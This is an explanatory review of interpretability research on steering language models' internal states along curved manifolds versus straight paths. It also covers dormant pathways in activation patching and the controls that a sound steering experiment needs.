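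The interventions replaced the model's state with a series of points on a path between two average states, $h_0$ and $h_1$. Straight, or linear, steering uses

$$\pi_{\text{lin}}(t)=(1-t)\,h_0+t\,h_1$$

where $t$ runs from 0 to 1. Steering along the curve, which Wurgaft and colleagues call manifold steering, uses

$$\pi_{\text{m}}(t)=s\big((1-t)\,u_0+t\,u_1\big),\qquad u_i=s^{-1}(h_i)$$

The function $s$ turns a coordinate into a point on the curve, and $s^{-1}$ does the reverse, so the second formula averages coordinates instead of states. On a weekday ring of radius one, the halfway point from Monday to Thursday along the curve lies on the ring, between Tuesday and Wednesday. The halfway point of the straight path is only 0.22 from the centre.

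Wurgaft and colleagues inserted 50 points from each path into 16 different questions. Along the curve, the model's most likely answer moved through the days in order. Along the straight path, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle of some paths unrelated words received more probability than any single day. To measure this, they took the output distribution $p$ at each point, found the nearest distribution $q$ on the output curve, and added up the distances

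$$-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i}$$

Low totals mean the steered outputs resemble those the model produces naturally. On average, the totals were about 2.8 times lower for the curved paths.

However, curved steering changed only the 64 principal components of each question's state and kept the rest, whereas straight steering replaced the whole state. Some of the damage along the straight path may therefore come from overwriting the rest of the state rather than from the path's shape.

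Oozeer, Raval and colleagues removed this difference in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* by sending both paths through the 64 components, using the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The weekday scores were then almost identical, at 0.1014 for the straight path and 0.1011 for the curve, and the straight path did slightly better on months and ages. But neither path steered the weekday answers well, since a day of the week was the model's top prediction at only 4% to 5% of the points. The near-tie could mean that the curve adds little or that the intervention was too weak to reveal a difference.

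### Searching in the reverse direction

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for internal states that would produce those outputs when inserted into the model. The search started from the straight line and used no information about the curve of internal states, but it ended closer to that curve than it started. The last two columns of the table give the match as an R².

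This is better evidence than the distance correlations, because the search could have settled elsewhere. But Wurgaft and colleagues helped the search by restricting it to the first 32 principal components, where natural states vary most. On three of the four tasks, they also penalized unusual vector lengths to keep the search from finding what they call a high-norm shortcut. The need for a penalty suggests that other, less natural states can produce the same outputs.

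### Moving one coordinate and holding another fixed

A single curve can't show whether steering along one coordinate changes others, so Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a surface. They assigned arbitrary words to the positions of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama the words from a long random walk on it. The model learned which words could follow which, and its states, averaged by grid position, formed a curved sheet. Moving the state along either direction of the sheet shifted the predicted position along the corresponding grid axis and left its position on the other axis nearly unchanged. This shows that the model responds to the two coordinates separately. But the fit used the true grid positions, so the experiment doesn't show that an unsupervised method would have found them.

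Another experiment, on the larger Llama 3.1 70B, varied the model's uncertainty. The model was less certain of its answers to weekday questions when the number to add was bigger, and each range of numbers had its own ring of states. Steering around a ring still moved the answer through the days in order, and the outputs were more uncertain on the rings for bigger numbers.

### The car on the hill

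Wurgaft and colleagues also trained a small video model on mountain car, a standard control problem in which a car must build up momentum to climb out of a valley. The model predicts the next frame from the current frame and an action, but doesn't choose the action. An encoder first turns each frame into a state of 64 numbers, and these states form a curve that follows the car's position.

Wurgaft and colleagues steered the encoder's state from one position to another, both along the curve and along a straight path. The car in the predicted frames moved smoothly up the hill when they followed the curve, but it blurred and then jumped to its destination when they took the straight path. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, which describes the same experiment for a general audience, adds that some straight paths cross another part of the curve, and the car then appears at the position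 for that part.

The frames are the convincing part of this experiment. The study also reports a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the state and output curves, compared with 0.06 for straight lines. But the researchers calculated the "output", a distribution over positions, from the encoder state's distance to points on the fitted curve. That definition largely guarantees both the match between the two curves and the success of the reverse search, which ended an average of 0.29 from the curve after starting from a straight line 2.22 away.

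### Beliefs about a stream of numbers

Weekdays and grid positions are discrete, and in the arithmetic questions the researchers steer the answer itself. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a continuous belief that a model has to infer. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a list of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched that distribution.

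Sarfati and colleagues recorded the states for means from 300 to 700 with the spread fixed at 100, and for spreads from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. Each set formed a smooth curve, and the two curves were roughly perpendicular. Similar shapes appeared in other language models. Linear probes identified which of nine means had generated a list, with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a probe trained on two neighbouring means did worse on means further along the curve, because the direction that separates neighbours changes along it.

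The model does not store the mean and the spread as separate vectors that it adds together. Sarfati and colleagues predicted the state for a new combination by adding the shift for the new mean and the shift for the new spread to the state for (500, 100), but the predictions missed the true states. A researcher who wants to change the mean and hold the spread fixed therefore can't rely on each having one fixed direction.

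In another experiment, the first 1,000 numbers had a mean of 300 and the rest a mean of 700, both with a spread of 100. The model's predicted mean moved quickly to 700, but its predicted spread widened after the switch and took about 300 tokens to return to 100. The internal states changed correspondingly, moving from the region for the first source, through states of high uncertainty, to the region for the second.

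Llama adapts much faster than an ideal observer that assumes all the numbers come from one fixed normal distribution. After 300 numbers from the new source, that observer would predict a mean of about 392 and a spread of about 196. When the source switched repeatedly between the two means, Llama's later adjustments were faster than its first, as if it had learned to expect switches. The model may well be approximating an ideal observer that allows for change, so the result of comparing a network with a computed belief depends on which process the researcher assumes.

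For the steering test, Sarfati and colleagues took last-layer states with a predicted mean of 300 and tried to shift the mean to 500 without changing the spread. The straight method adds a fraction $\alpha$ of the difference between two average states:

$$\tilde x=x_{300}+\alpha\,(\bar x_{700}-\bar x_{300})$$

At $\alpha=0.5$, this should give a mean near 500. But when straight steering moved the mean to 500, the predicted spread was much larger than 100. Steering along a curve through the average states for the intermediate means kept the spread close to 100. Steering along a smoothly changing series of probe directions also worked, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

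The spread makes this a stricter test than the weekday one, because Sarfati and colleagues knew in advance that it should stay at 100, and only one of the two paths kept it there. The intermediate states also occur naturally, since a list of numbers can have any mean, but *Spokes, not a Ring* found few natural states between the days in the weekday ring. Short straight segments from each day to the next might have steered the model as well as the smooth curve did.

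Both studies intervened close to the output, where the states of any network that predicts well must reflect its predictions. Their results show that the last few layers respond to position along the curve, but not whether earlier layers use the same coordinate for intermediate steps. Wurgaft and colleagues leave that question to future work.

### Coordinates fitted with labels

Neither study tested a coordinate found by an unsupervised method. Wurgaft and colleagues grouped states by the correct answer, and Sarfati and colleagues grouped them by the true mean or spread. Even for weekdays, where the angle came from PCA, computing the seven averages required labels, and the researchers chose a closed curve. Wurgaft and colleagues say that an unsupervised procedure would make their methods much more widely applicable.

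Oozeer and colleagues came closer to testing whether a network uses a coordinate found by unsupervised manifold learning. They trained an autoencoder whose two coordinates reproduced distances that PHATE, a relative of diffusion maps, calculated from the internal states alone. Paths in these coordinates failed to steer the model. For weekdays, the probability of the target day at the end of these paths was 0.049, the same as for the straight path.

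A second version learned from Hellinger distances between the model's outputs and replaced all 4,096 entries of the state. At the end of its paths, the target day had a probability of 0.202 and was the model's top prediction 76% of the time. This version needs a list of the seven day names but no label for each question. For letters and ages, the model's outputs were less natural along this version's paths than along the straight path.

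The PHATE version's failure does not show that coordinates need information about outputs to be useful for steering. That version changed only the 64 principal components, and versions that changed the same components but learned from weekday outputs also failed, as did the labelled curve. The method of insertion may have caused these failures, but Oozeer and colleagues did not try the straight line or the labelled curve with all 4,096 entries.

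A fair test of an unsupervised coordinate would not need labels to predict the result. A researcher could compute the coordinate on one set of inputs, then average the network's states and natural outputs at each value of the coordinate. They could use the averaged states to move the states of new inputs to a chosen value, and compare the resulting outputs with the averaged outputs for that value. For a belief coordinate, they should also check predictions several tokens ahead, because different beliefs can lead to the same next-token prediction.

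### Pathways the network doesn't normally use

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, analyzed activation patching, which copies all or part of a state from one run into another. To copy only the part along a direction $v$ of length one from run A into run B, the researcher computes

$$x_B'=x_B+\big(v^{\top}x_A-v^{\top}x_B\big)\,v$$

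Suppose a state has two entries. The first is 1 in run A and −1 in run B, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 in both runs, although later layers would respond if it changed. So $x_A=(1,0)$ and $x_B=(-1,0)$, and neither entry accounts for any difference in output. Now patch along the diagonal, $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The formula gives

$$x_B'=(-1,0)+\sqrt2\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1)=(0,1)$$

The second entry has changed from 0 to 1, a value it has in neither run, and the output changes. The runs differ along the diagonal because of an entry that later layers ignore, while moving along the diagonal affects the output through the second entry, which is normally inactive. This arrangement, which Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway, could lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the diagonal carries the variable. They found such a direction in a real language model, in a layer that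 earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task.

Other researchers dispute this interpretation because the same result would occur if the layer contained two active parts whose effects normally cancel. The patch would then reveal something real. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because it would require cancelling pairs in very many layers. They also argue that patches to the residual stream are less prone to the problem.

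The problem can also occur in the residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared patching along learned directions with patching the whole state at the same place. They proved that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the output the other way. In the example above, patching along the other diagonal gives $(0,-1)$, which cancels the first effect exactly, and patching the whole state does nothing.

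In one test, the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a short movie review. Copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 changed the answer 10% as much as replacing the entire review did. Copying only the state's component along one direction, trained to change the answer, changed it 86% as much. Holding the model's attention patterns fixed removed 89% of that effect, so the direction worked mainly by changing where the model attended. When the direction was instead trained to match the effect of copying the whole state, most of the excess over that effect disappeared.

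This objection applies less to coordinates that come from the states alone, because nobody selected them for their effect on the output. On most of their tasks, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that a simple difference between average states, which requires no training, had 0.88 times the whole-state effect in total. The objection applies more to Wurgaft and colleagues' reverse search, which looks for whatever states produce the desired outputs. Its result is still informative because the search moved towards the natural states anyway.

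### Controls for a steering test

The simplest control is to push the state equally far in random directions, to test whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses this control when it steers a model from one language towards another. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the chosen one, with a typical cosine of about 0.016.

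Random directions can be a weak control. On average, only 1.6% of a random push's squared length falls within any given 64-dimensional subspace, so most of the push goes into directions where natural states may hardly vary. A stricter control draws the random directions from the leading principal components, or moves the state equally far along a different coordinate of the same manifold.

Researchers should also measure how close the steered states are to natural ones. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls a steered state divergent if it lies outside the natural states of the class it is meant to represent. Some divergence is harmless, but it can activate pathways that natural inputs leave inactive. Even a steered state that is an average of natural states may be far from all of them, as the centre of a ring is from the points on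 it.

On the idealized weekday ring, the midpoint of the straight path from Monday to Thursday is 0.81 from the nearest day, and the midpoint of the curved path is 0.45 away. The curved path is more natural, but both midpoints lie in gaps between days. Strange outputs from the straight path are weak evidence that the network uses the curve, because many networks would respond oddly to such an unusual state. Outputs that follow the order of the days along the curve are stronger evidence.

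Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the whole-state effect next to any steering effect. If the chosen direction has an effect at a given place in the network but the whole state does not, the result is not evidence that the network normally uses that place. They also recommend repeating the test with attention held fixed, which shows how much of the effect comes from changes in attention.

Finally, a researcher can remove the coordinate instead of moving it. *Steering the Language Axis* does this for a direction $d$ of length one by setting every state's position along it to the average:

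$$h'=h-\big((h-\mu)^{\top}d\big)\,d$$

where $\mu$ is the average state. For a curved coordinate, removing one direction isn't enough, because a ring leaves information in two. If performance falls by more than it does for random directions, the network probably relies on what the researcher removed. If it doesn't fall, the coordinate may still matter in normal operation. Makelov and colleagues point to earlier findings that some components of language models are usually inactive but take over when a researcher disables another.
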